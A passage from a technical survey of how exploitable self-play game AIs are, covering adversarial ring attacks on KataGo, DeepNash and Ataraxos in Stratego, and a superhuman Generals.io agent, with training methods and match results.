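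One other defence looks promising but has not faced a new attacker trained to beat it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In games started from 24 positions where the original attacker had already set up a ring, the attacker beat an ordinary convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The mixed design helps with rings, but all of Tseng and colleagues' defences had also looked good against the original attack.

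### Whether unusual opponents matter

A defender of KataGo could reply that these positions almost never occur between normal players. People had used the program to practise and analyse their games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. KataGo is still strong against normal opponents despite the attacks.

But the reply implies that KataGo's skill depends on how its opponents behave. A player who understood captures in general would not need to have seen many rings. Tseng and colleagues define a precise test for this, called *human robustness*. In the test, an all-knowing observer can stop the game and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose a move. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately turn its loss into a win. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could stop the ring attacks practically every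 time by capturing the group inside the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the stones.

Human robustness is a better measure than exploitability for deciding whether KataGo lacks something that people have, because it excludes losses to clever lines that no human would have seen. This is a much weaker standard than never losing to a trained attacker, which would be unfair to demand because perfect play in Go is out of reach.

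The failure of the first defence is further evidence against the reply. KataGo trained regularly on rings, but later versions still misjudged new kinds of ring that people find no harder than the old ones. The program seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring but not the general principle. More varied examples might eventually be enough, because defending against any one known attack takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

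### Whether attacks are becoming more expensive

Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more compute per percentage point of win rate against the defended KataGo of May 2023 than against the undefended one. They thought that much more defensive training might eventually raise the compute needed for an attack beyond what is practical. Tseng and colleagues also found that their defences made attacks harder. They noticed that one later attacker always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that the defence had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

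KataGo's official training has had less encouraging results. The attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 47% after the first months of defence, but later attackers reached 65% and then 75%. In total, each ring attack took between 9% and 13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Because that training kept growing, the attacks generally needed more computing over time, although the one on the May 2024 version needed less than the one on the December 2023 version.

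An attacker can also reuse earlier work. By subtracting the cost of the attacker that each one started from, one can work out how much additional training each new ring attack needed:

| Version of KataGo | Additional training (V100 GPU-days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | about 1,100 | 65% |
| May 2024 | about 290 | 75% |

The last figure is less than 1% of the compute behind the May 2024 version. The comparison is rough, because the researchers also improved their training settings, and three attacks are too few to establish a trend. But they don't support the claim that KataGo's defence was steadily raising the compute needed to attack it. The nine-round defence did better against deep search but weakened normal play.

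Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the most likely cause of the weakness. Nothing in self-play leads two copies with the same blind spot to build a ring, so they never learn how to punish one. The researchers suggest training against a more varied population, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium. AlphaStar trained against a varied population in its league and still lost to cannon rushes.

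All this evidence comes from programs trained with search, so it doesn't directly measure how exploitable a model-free policy would be in Go. But it does show that a program can reach superhuman strength through self-play and still make basic errors. A model-free policy faces the same kind of opponents in training and has no search to correct its mistakes during play.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

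In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul. The match is a poor test of whether strong Go programs are exploitable, because Shin played with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), his estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start of the deciding game.

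Exploitability is what an opponent gains beyond the result of perfect play. With two extra stones, a perfect player would almost certainly beat even a flawless opponent every time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, Shin averaged one-third of a point per game, less than a perfect player would have earned from the same starting position. The score therefore doesn't show that KataGo was exploitable.

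Shin also won through strong conventional play. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he said before the match that he planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. An unusual second move by KataGo upset that plan in the first game, and he resigned after 245 moves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that in the second game he followed a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board early. He later started a fight in the centre and won by 4.5 points, then won the third game by 11.5 points. None of these reports mentions a ring attack or any other trick.

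KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game plus extra time, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin said that people cannot beat such programs in an even game, and that he could not be sure of winning consistently even with two stones.

The match offers a small clue about how KataGo adapts. Shin told the Korea Times that the program doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A human expert who gives a weaker player a head start often complicates the game and waits for mistakes. A program trained by playing its equals may be less likely to learn this, much as OpenAI Five undervalued its five-hero push. But KataGo's surprising second move ruined a month of Shin's preparation, and one player's impression of three games can't settle the question. Pelrine's wins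 are much stronger evidence of a weakness, because he gave the program a nine-stone head start and still won.

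## Stratego: from DeepNash to Ataraxos

Always making the same move in a given position would be a weakness in Stratego, though it would not hurt a perfect Go player, whose opponent already sees the whole board. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten grid before the game, so the opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. Players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the pieces' ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player usually wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

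The higher-ranked piece usually wins, but a few pieces have special rules. The Marshal has the highest rank, 10, but loses if the low-ranked Spy attacks it. Bombs cannot move and destroy every attacker except a Miner. Scouts, rank 2, can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line.

Each Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, whereas a Texas hold 'em player holds one of 1,326 possible hands. A player who always puts the Flag in the same corner will lose it to an opponent who notices the habit, and chasing an enemy Colonel only with stronger pieces reveals which pieces are strong. Good play therefore has to be partly random, as in poker, and a program that plays predictably should be easy to exploit. Because players take turns, fast reactions and precise control cannot explain a program's wins.

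### The three steps of R-NaD

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by model-free self-play, without using human games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes its training algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which repeats three steps.

First, the algorithm changes the rewards. It chooses a reference policy $\rho$ and penalises each player for moving away from it. When player $k$ takes action $a_k$, the deviation from the reference is

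$$d_k = \ln \pi_k(a_k) - \ln \rho_k(a_k),$$

which is positive if the player now takes that action more often than the reference policy would. Player 1's reward then changes from $r_1$ to

$$r_1 - \eta\,(d_1 - d_2),$$

and player 2's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each player therefore loses reward for its own deviations and gains reward from the opponent's. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

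Next, both players learn in this modified game. Actions that score better than the policy's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. The modified rewards make the learning settle on a single pair of policies, whereas with the original rewards the policies would keep cycling.

Finally, that pair becomes the new reference policy, and the process starts again. It must repeat because the penalty pulls each result toward the old reference and away from the true equilibrium.

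Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the process on matching pennies. Both reference policies start by showing heads 99.9% of the time, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The first row after the start gives their result, and the other rows continue the calculation:

| Rounds of R-NaD | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.633 |
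| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

R-NaD is closely related to magnetic mirror descent, with a magnet that lags the current policy. The proof that it reaches an equilibrium assumes that each round runs to completion with exact values. DeepNash approximated every round with a neural network, so the proof does not guarantee that its final policy was close to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues wrote that it converged to an approximate equilibrium, but they did not measure how close it came, because nobody can compute a best response in Stratego. In the small games where Rudolph and colleagues could measure exploitability, R-NaD's policies were usually more exploitable than PPO's.

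### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

DeepNash learned to hide information. In one game it chased an opponent's Colonel with an unidentified Scout. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and brought up the Spy to capture it, but lost the Spy instead. In another game DeepNash moved its Marshal in a way that suggested a weak piece, and the opponent lost a Colonel by attacking it.

DeepNash also gave up pieces for information. In one game it had lost a Major and a Colonel while its opponent still had every piece of those ranks or higher. But it had identified most of the opponent's strongest pieces and had revealed none of its own remaining pieces. Its value function rated the position 0.403 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a 70% chance of winning, and it won the game.

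Speed cannot account for the strategic competence in these examples, since the reward for keeping a piece hidden may come hundreds of moves later. Perolat and colleagues picked the examples themselves, and they caution that words like "deception" describe how a human observer would interpret the moves. DeepNash had no model of what its opponent believed, but self-play is enough to produce a bluff if chasing a Colonel with a Scout wins more often, on average, against opponents who have to guess what the chasing piece is.

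### Hand-written corrections

The trained network did not play entirely on its own. Perolat and colleagues added several corrections that took effect during play:

- DeepNash dropped every move with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities.
- A rule limited how often it could threaten the same piece by moving back and forth, which annoyed human opponents and sometimes turned a winning game into a draw.
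- An adjustment to the network's input made a draw seem closer than it was, so that the program attacked sooner.
- A memory rule assumed, for example, that a Spy would always attack a known Marshal, so a piece that passed up the chance could not be the Spy.
- A check looked two moves ahead and removed moves that appeared to be mistakes even if the hidden pieces were as favourable as possible.

The first correction matters because the network gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. If the chance of a serious blunder is 0.1% per turn, a player has a 39% chance of making at least one over 500 turns. An opponent who knows this can shuffle pieces and wait for the blunder.

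The two-move check is a small form of test-time search that changed fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns in games against people. Neither this check nor the memory rule significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them. They were useful because DeepNash still made certain mistakes against people after self-play training. Its copies did not punish these mistakes, so self-play results could not reveal them. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked with DeepMind, found some of them by playing successive versions.

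### DeepNash against human players

In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games platform, and won 42. This put it third in the platform's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs, none of which it had played in training. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), an article for general readers, said that Stratego had "now been mastered".

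That was premature. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, point out that most players had left Gravon by then. Gravon's final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level. They also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games had the same limitation.

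DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in demonstration games against people at the 2023 Stratego World Championship. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. DeepNash had shown that model-free learning could reach expert level in a game with an enormous amount of hidden information, but the best humans still played better.

### How Ataraxos learned

Ataraxos, a much smaller project, overtook them in July 2025. Sokota and colleagues built it at four American universities, combining model-free self-play with test-time search. *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

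Ataraxos has a setup network, which places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network, which chooses the moves. They train together, with the setup network supplying the starting positions and both learning from the results of the games. Neither uses search during training. Sokota and colleagues tried several methods that did, but found they slowed the games too much to be worthwhile.

Both networks learn with PPO's clipped objective and two extra penalties. One limits how far the policy moves in a single update. The other, regularisation, rewards randomness in the setups and pulls the move network toward a policy that picks a random piece and then a random move for it. Sokota and colleagues' main idea was to start with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduce both as the policy improved.

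Matching pennies shows why the two belong together. Near the equilibrium, two learners with step size $\eta$ spiral outward by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per update, while regularisation of strength $\alpha$ shrinks the spiral by a factor of $1+\alpha\eta$. For small steps, the learners move inward if

$$\alpha > \frac{\eta}{2} \quad \text{(approximately)}.$$

With a step size of 0.4, the regularisation strength $\alpha$ has to be about 0.19, while with a step size of 0.04, 0.02 is enough. Large steps speed up early progress, but they need strong regularisation, which distorts the final policy. Taking smaller steps later in training allows weaker regularisation, which reduces the distortion.

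Sokota and colleagues weakened the regularisation of Ataraxos's move network from the start of training. They kept the learning rate constant until about the 2,300th round, then lowered it to a twentieth of its original value by about the 35,000th. Between those rounds, the regularisation fell by a little more than half. The policy remained weak when they reduced the regularisation too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the policy improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

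The training was cheap compared with DeepNash's:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |

The DeepNash figure relies on one developer's memory of how long training took, and the Ataraxos figure covers the final training run but not the experiments before it. The difference is still too large for these uncertainties to matter much.

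Each side has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so 160 million games can cover only a tiny share of the starting positions. Ataraxos must therefore generalise to new positions rather than rely on memorisation alone. KataGo also generalises, but it still fails when it faces a large ring.

### Searching when the pieces are hidden

A Go program can look ahead from the position on the board, but in Stratego part of the position is hidden. Sokota and colleagues therefore trained a third network, the *belief network*, on the finished policy's games against itself. Given everything one player has seen, it produces likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.

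Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws a set of possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, it draws about 50.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, it simulates the next 40 moves of the game, with the move network playing both sides.
3. It averages the move network's value estimates at the ends of these simulations, which gives a value $\hat{q}$ for each legal move.
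4. It adjusts the probabilities from the move network in favour of the moves with higher values, and picks a move at random from the result.

The last step is one more regularised update, this time for a single position. If $\pi_\theta(m)$ is the move network's probability for move $m$ and $\rho(m)$ is the random policy's, the new probability is

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(m) \propto \left[e^{\hat{q}(m)}\,\rho(m)^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(m)^{\beta}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}},$$

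with $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose the move network chooses between two moves with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the random policy treats them alike, and the simulations value the second move 0.03 higher. That amounts to a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning. The search then changes the probabilities to 27% and 73%. It shifts strongly toward the better move but remains unpredictable.

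This search does not adapt to its opponent. It guesses the hidden pieces and simulates replies as if the opponent played like Ataraxos. As a result, it will not detect a human's habit that Ataraxos could punish, and it may start from the wrong arrangements if a human's play leads to wrong predictions from the belief network. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training to help it handle unfamiliar play.

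### The match with Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% counting draws as half a win. Top players rarely beat one another by anywhere near this margin, because everyone has to take risks against hidden pieces.

Niemeijer had a good chance to find weaknesses in Ataraxos. The match lasted three weeks, so he could prepare between games, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. De Boer considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for Ataraxos. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* shows all 20 games.

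A few days later, Ataraxos played attendees of the 2025 World Championship in a demonstration. It won 38 games and lost two. DeepNash had lost almost a third of its games at the corresponding event two years earlier.

Players said Ataraxos played differently from human champions. It put strong pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner more often than people do, and it moved in ways that made its pieces hard to identify. It avoided some common bluffs but used others that people consider far too risky. When it was behind, it delayed and harassed its opponent. In the opening, it would accept a draw if attacking was likely to worsen its position. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos does not overcorrect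 or give away its secrets.

The players also thought Ataraxos was better than people at long-term positional play and at playing with less information than its opponent. These are impressions, but they describe what strategic competence would look like, and mechanical skill would not explain them.

Ataraxos had two smaller advantages. Its inputs recorded which pieces had ever threatened, fled from or declined to attack which others, all of which a person has to remember. It also needed only about 1.26 seconds per move, when each player had 15 minutes plus three seconds per move. One game lasted 1,420 moves. If that counts both players' moves, Niemeijer had just over four seconds on average for each of his. Sokota and colleagues did not test whether more time would have helped him.

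### How well the match tests exploitability

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, Niemeijer averaged −0.70 per game. A player with a reliable exploit would have a positive average. Twenty games with time to prepare are a much better test than OG's two games against OpenAI Five or DeepNash's anonymous games on Gravon. The closest comparison is ROA-Star's 20-game matches in StarCraft II, where two of the three professionals tied.

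But KataGo's users missed its trouble with rings for years, so a failed human search is only weak evidence that a program has no serious weakness. A champion with 20 games will mostly try good Stratego, perhaps with some adjustments, and may never find a weakness that can be exploited only by playing badly.

A trained exploiter would be a stricter test, but Sokota and colleagues do not report training one against Ataraxos, nor do Perolat and colleagues for DeepNash. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Ataraxos is hard for expert humans to exploit over 20 games, but it sets no upper limit on what a best response could win. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run the test. They cannot do the same with DeepNash, whose code DeepMind says no longer works.

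### The policy with and without search

Ataraxos's move network can play without search by choosing directly from its own probabilities, which takes about four milliseconds. Sokota and colleagues compared this purely model-free version with several versions of the search, rating each by its results against a fixed opponent:

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
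| Short search (200 simulations, 10 moves deep) | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search (1,000 simulations, 40 moves deep) | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Full search, random guesses about hidden pieces | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Full search, no penalty for leaving the policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Full search adds 123 points, which would mean scoring about 67% against the policy alone. Much of the gain depends on the belief network. When the search instead inferred the hidden pieces by assuming the opponent had set up and moved at random, it added only 53 points.

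The last row is the most informative about robustness. Without the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy, the program played far worse than with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search used the move network to simulate the opponent, so without the penalty it chose moves that exploited that network's peculiarities and failed against anyone else. Self-play carries the same risk, because a program that trains against itself can learn moves that work only against itself, but here the problem arose within the search for a single move.

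Nobody tested the policy alone against Niemeijer in the full game. His 15% score puts him roughly 300 Elo points below the program with search, so a policy 123 points weaker might still have scored around 74% against him. This estimate is rough because, as Sokota and colleagues note, Elo ratings are unreliable when both sides play at random.

A direct test exists for Barrage Stratego, a faster version with fewer pieces. The belief network was still in training when the matches began, so Sokota and colleagues first used the policy alone. Each series had 50 games, and the players again knew that the program would not adapt:

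| Opponent (world ranking) | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4th) | Policy alone | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot (3rd) | Policy alone | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1st) | Policy alone | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1st) | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

Without search or human data, the policy won 91 games and lost 50 against three of the world's four best players. This is some of the clearest evidence that model-free self-play can produce superior strategy. Reflexes gave the program no advantage, although the clock allowed players only five minutes plus one second per move.

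The 55% score against Niemeijer in the first series could have been luck. So could the improvement to 67% with search, since a gap that large between two 50-game series would arise by chance about one time in five. But the second series was a harder test, because Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same setup network and a similar style. Most of the playing strength was already in the policy, but the second series and the Elo results together suggest that search turned a narrow lead into a comfortable one.

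### Other games, other policies

Sokota and colleagues also applied the method to two card games that differ greatly from Stratego. In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to play cards in the right order, but each sees everyone's cards except their own. The highest possible score is 25. Search greatly increased the share of perfect games, especially with five players:

| Players | Perfect games, policy alone | Perfect games, all players using search |
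|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

All the players in these games came from the same training, so the results do not show how Ataraxos would cooperate with a stranger.

In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, two "peasants" team up against a "landlord". The policy alone beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program, by an average of 0.152 points per deal, and adding search raised this to 0.199. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search mainly helps the peasants coordinate. Against the policy alone, search improved the peasants' result by 0.12 and the landlord's by about 0.10, but the margin of error is too wide to say that the peasants gained more.

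The equilibrium guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not apply to Hanabi, or to *dou dizhu* when the peasants act independently. Success in these games shows that the training method is useful beyond the setting that motivated it. It does not show whether a trained policy transfers, because Sokota and colleagues trained new networks for each game and changed many of the settings. Even Barrage Stratego, which uses the same kinds of pieces, needed its own policy and 12 more days of training on four processors. A human Stratego champion can start playing Barrage immediately, as Niemeijer's top ranking in both suggests, though reaching that ranking probably took practice in each.

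Ataraxos did handle one small rule change without retraining. During training, a game ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, but the match with Niemeijer used a limit of 200. Training with the shorter limit produced a stronger player than training with the 200-move limit, perhaps because it discouraged aimless moves. The network received the number of moves since the last battle as a fraction of the limit, so this input still ran from 0 to 1 as a draw approached. Because Sokota and colleagues had built the adjustment into the input, the policy did not have to infer the effect of the new rule.

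## Generals.io: superhuman play from plain self-play

Unlike Ataraxos and DeepNash, Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent chooses every move directly from its network, without search or hand-written corrections. It also learned without human games, intermediate rewards or a population of opponents, so its results are unusually direct evidence of what model-free self-play can achieve in a real-time strategy game.

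### Fog, growth and timing

In the one-on-one game, each player starts with a single cell, the *general*, on a grid up to 23 cells wide. About a fifth of the cells are impassable mountains. On each half-second turn, each player can move either half the units on one of their cells, or all but one, to a neighbouring cell. Opposing units cancel one for one, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general.

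Players see only their own cells and the cells touching them. A scoreboard shows each side's total army and land but not where the units are. A player can therefore reveal some units on one side of the map to draw the defenders there, then send the main army unseen to the other side.

A player's general produces one unit every two turns, and every 50 turns each ordinary cell the player owns gains one unit. Capturing a cell just before that moment rather than just after it brings the cell's first unit almost 50 turns sooner. Players can also capture neutral castles, which produce units as fast as a general. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, which the castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace, and its new owner is easier to attack in the meantime.

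### The training recipe

The network is a transformer with 15 million parameters, about a tenth as many as OpenAI Five had. It has no memory of its own, so its input includes information from earlier turns, such as how many enemy units a cell held when the agent last saw it and how long ago that was. The network also receives the opponent's army and land totals for the last 512 turns. The designers chose which information to keep, but the agent had to learn how to use it.

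Training used PPO with an undiscounted reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Matej Straka's web page *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Charles University) explains that discounting would make a losing agent stall to postpone the −1 and a winning agent take unnecessary risks to get its +1 sooner.

An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-size map, so it would have almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two generals only two to six steps apart. Whenever the agent beat a random player in at least 60% of games, they moved the generals further apart, until they were at least 17 steps apart, as in the real game.

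They also discarded three-quarters of the data. After each batch of games, the program ranked all the recorded moves by the size of their estimated advantage, whether positive or negative, and trained only on the top 25%. Many games are decided long before they end, and the remaining moves have advantages close to zero. To test this *top-advantage filtering*, the researchers trained five agents with each setting for 24 hours:

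| Share of moves kept | Training rounds in 24 hours | Average Elo | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,669–2,133 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,859–2,007 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,763–1,989 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,721–1,796 |

Filtering helped mainly because each round took less time. After the same number of turns of play, the filtered and unfiltered agents were about equally strong.

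Finally, the network that played against people was a running average of the networks from training. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after round $t$, the averaged parameters are

$$\bar{\theta}_t = 0.999\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t,$$

which draws mostly on the last 1,000 rounds. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average keeps responses to styles of play that the newest network no longer meets in self-play. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play, although averaging a network's parameters is not the same as averaging its policies.

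In three large training runs, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every comparison from round 4,000 onward. Its lead averaged 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won, but had shrunk to 32 points by round 39,000. Averaging therefore makes the agent stronger, but these comparisons don't show whether it also makes the agent harder to exploit. Straka and colleagues do not report the agent's worst result against its own past versions, the measure that showed forgetting in AlphaStar's self-play ablation.

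The final training run took seven days on four H200 processors. The published settings imply about 40 billion turns of play, which would take about 630 years at the browser game's normal speed.

### Two months on the public ladder

From 8 April to 8 June 2026, Straka and colleagues ran one frozen version of the agent on the game's public ladder. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the test. The site's ratings, called stars, are cautious estimates of skill that rise as a player's results become more certain. The agent's rating peaked at 121.9 stars, while no other player ended any of those weeks above 107.9.

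| Opponent | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans rated 100 or above | 158 | 69.6% |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| Humans rated 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Humans rated below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% |

The agent won 189–67 against Mithraaaa and 32–18 against shimatetsu, the two highest-rated humans. These totals include 15 games played after the two months, up to 20 September.

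Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, combining accounts known to belong to the same person. The agent came first in all six versions of the calculation, but in the version that gives most weight to recent games, there was an 11% chance that another regular player was at least as strong. The case for calling the agent superhuman is still good, and its head-to-head results against Mithraaaa do not depend on any rating formula.

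### What the losses reveal

The agent lost about 30% of its games against players rated 100 or above. Some losses are unavoidable in a game with hidden information, because an opponent can guess correctly where the agent's general is. The map can also favour one side. The game's *Version History* records a February 2025 change that made the land around the two generals more equal in ladder games, but the starting positions are still not identical. Luck may also explain many of the losses to players rated below 80, who won almost 12% of their games against the agent.

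If the agent had a weakness like KataGo's, someone who could exploit it reliably, perhaps even a weak player, would win most of their games. Nobody who played the agent at least ten times during the two months won more than half. The closest, KyIe VaIentine, won 9 of 21. Mithraaaa and shimatetsu together accounted for 82 of the agent's 192 losses to humans, as one would expect if people were winning mainly through skill.

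The top players also had far more chances to adapt than the professionals in earlier cases. Mithraaaa played the frozen agent 256 times, far more than the fifty games N0tail thought OG would need against OpenAI Five, but won only 26%. According to Charles University, the two top players knew their opponent was a bot, unlike the people who played AlphaStar and DeepNash on anonymous ladders. But nobody paid them to look for weaknesses, whereas Sokota's team had paid Niemeijer to do so.

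The published figures do not show whether opponents improved against the agent over time, because Straka and colleagues give no win rates by date. There are only indirect clues:

- The agent won 72% of its games against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu during the two months, and 12 of 15 afterwards. This gives no sign that they had learned to beat it, but 15 games are too few to rule out a modest improvement.
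- Its lead in the weekly standings was between 2.7 and 10.0 stars in the first four weeks, and between 16.8 and 20.4 in the last three. This too gives no sign of decline, but the lead also depends on which top players were active and how many games each had played.

ROA-Star's professional opponents improved noticeably within 20 games. An average over two months could hide a similar trend, but Straka and colleagues have released the dated replays, so other researchers could check for one.

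### The aggressive agent of 2025

A year earlier, the same project had produced an agent whose play was narrow and exploitable. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained a network to imitate strong players in 16,320 human games, then improved it with PPO and self-play. With only wins and losses as rewards, the agent settled on gathering an army and attacking. Charles University reports that this raised it from around the top 150 players to the top 100, but people who could defend well and build a lasting advantage beat it.

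Straka and Schmid corrected this with *reward shaping*. They gave each position $s$ a score $\phi(s)$, which is higher when the agent has more land, units and castles than its opponent, and added the change in this score to the reward for each move:

$$r' = r + \phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the position after the move. Over a whole game, the added terms cancel except for the score of the starting position, provided the final position scores zero. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but it rewards the learner immediately for gaining territory. The shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one. Training against three recent versions instead of one made it stronger. The final agent reached the top 25, although it won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

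The 2026 agent used neither correction and became much stronger, so plain self-play does not inevitably lead to reckless attacking. Researchers at Charles University attribute the difference mainly to the amount of training experience. The old simulator was so slow that the 2025 agent learned from only 143 million samples, several hundred times fewer than the 2026 agent. Attacking worked well enough that small changes to the policy rarely improved it, and the agent had too little practice to discover slower plans.

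Several other things had changed too, and no experiment separates the effects of all these changes. The 2025 agent first learned from human play, and most of its network stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. The new agent started from random parameters, and reinforcement learning updated its whole network. The 2025 agent's convolutional network also had trouble judging distances, which Straka and Schmid think is one reason it sometimes got stuck in dead ends between mountains. The new agent's network could relate distant parts of the map directly.

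Straka and colleagues tested reward shaping separately by training four agents with it and four without. The shaped agents won 75% of direct games against the others after 24 hours and 65% after 48 hours. By then, two of the four matched pairs were level, while the shaped agent still had a large lead in the other two. This contradicts the Charles University page, which reports that shaping slowed early learning and later made it unstable. The paper is better evidence because it repeats each condition and describes the settings in full.

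After 24 hours, the unshaped agents had already played about 1.3 billion turns, many times more than the 2025 agent. More experience evidently reduces the need for shaping only gradually. The final agent trained on about 15 times as many turns as the agents in the 48-hour test. Straka and colleagues expect shaping to help even less at that scale, but they did not train a shaped agent for that long. They also did not measure whether the unshaped agents were too aggressive or simply weaker.

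The 2025 result still matters for judging other programs, because an agent whose training stopped too early can look narrow even if its method could produce better play. Early versions of OpenAI Five looked narrow for this reason.

### A guess at the hidden general

A transformer uses *attention heads*, components that determine how much one part of the input influences another. Straka and colleagues found that most heads in their agent had no clear function, but one seemed to track the enemy general. This head feeds the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning.

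At the start of a game, the head's attention covers a broad band some distance from the agent's own general, which fits the rule that the two generals must be at least 17 steps apart. When the players meet, the attention narrows to a few areas. In one game, it then moved toward a single area even though no new enemy units had come into view. This may be because an opponent who had started closer would already have attacked.

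To measure this, Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 blocks of three by three cells and recorded where the attention was strongest in 2,048 self-play games:

| Stage of the game | On the general's block | Within one block |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

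The 79% figure is much better than random guessing, but "within one block" covers up to 81 cells. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because once the players have met, the position of the enemy's land gives a strong hint. A simple rule that guesses from visible enemy cells would be a fairer comparison.

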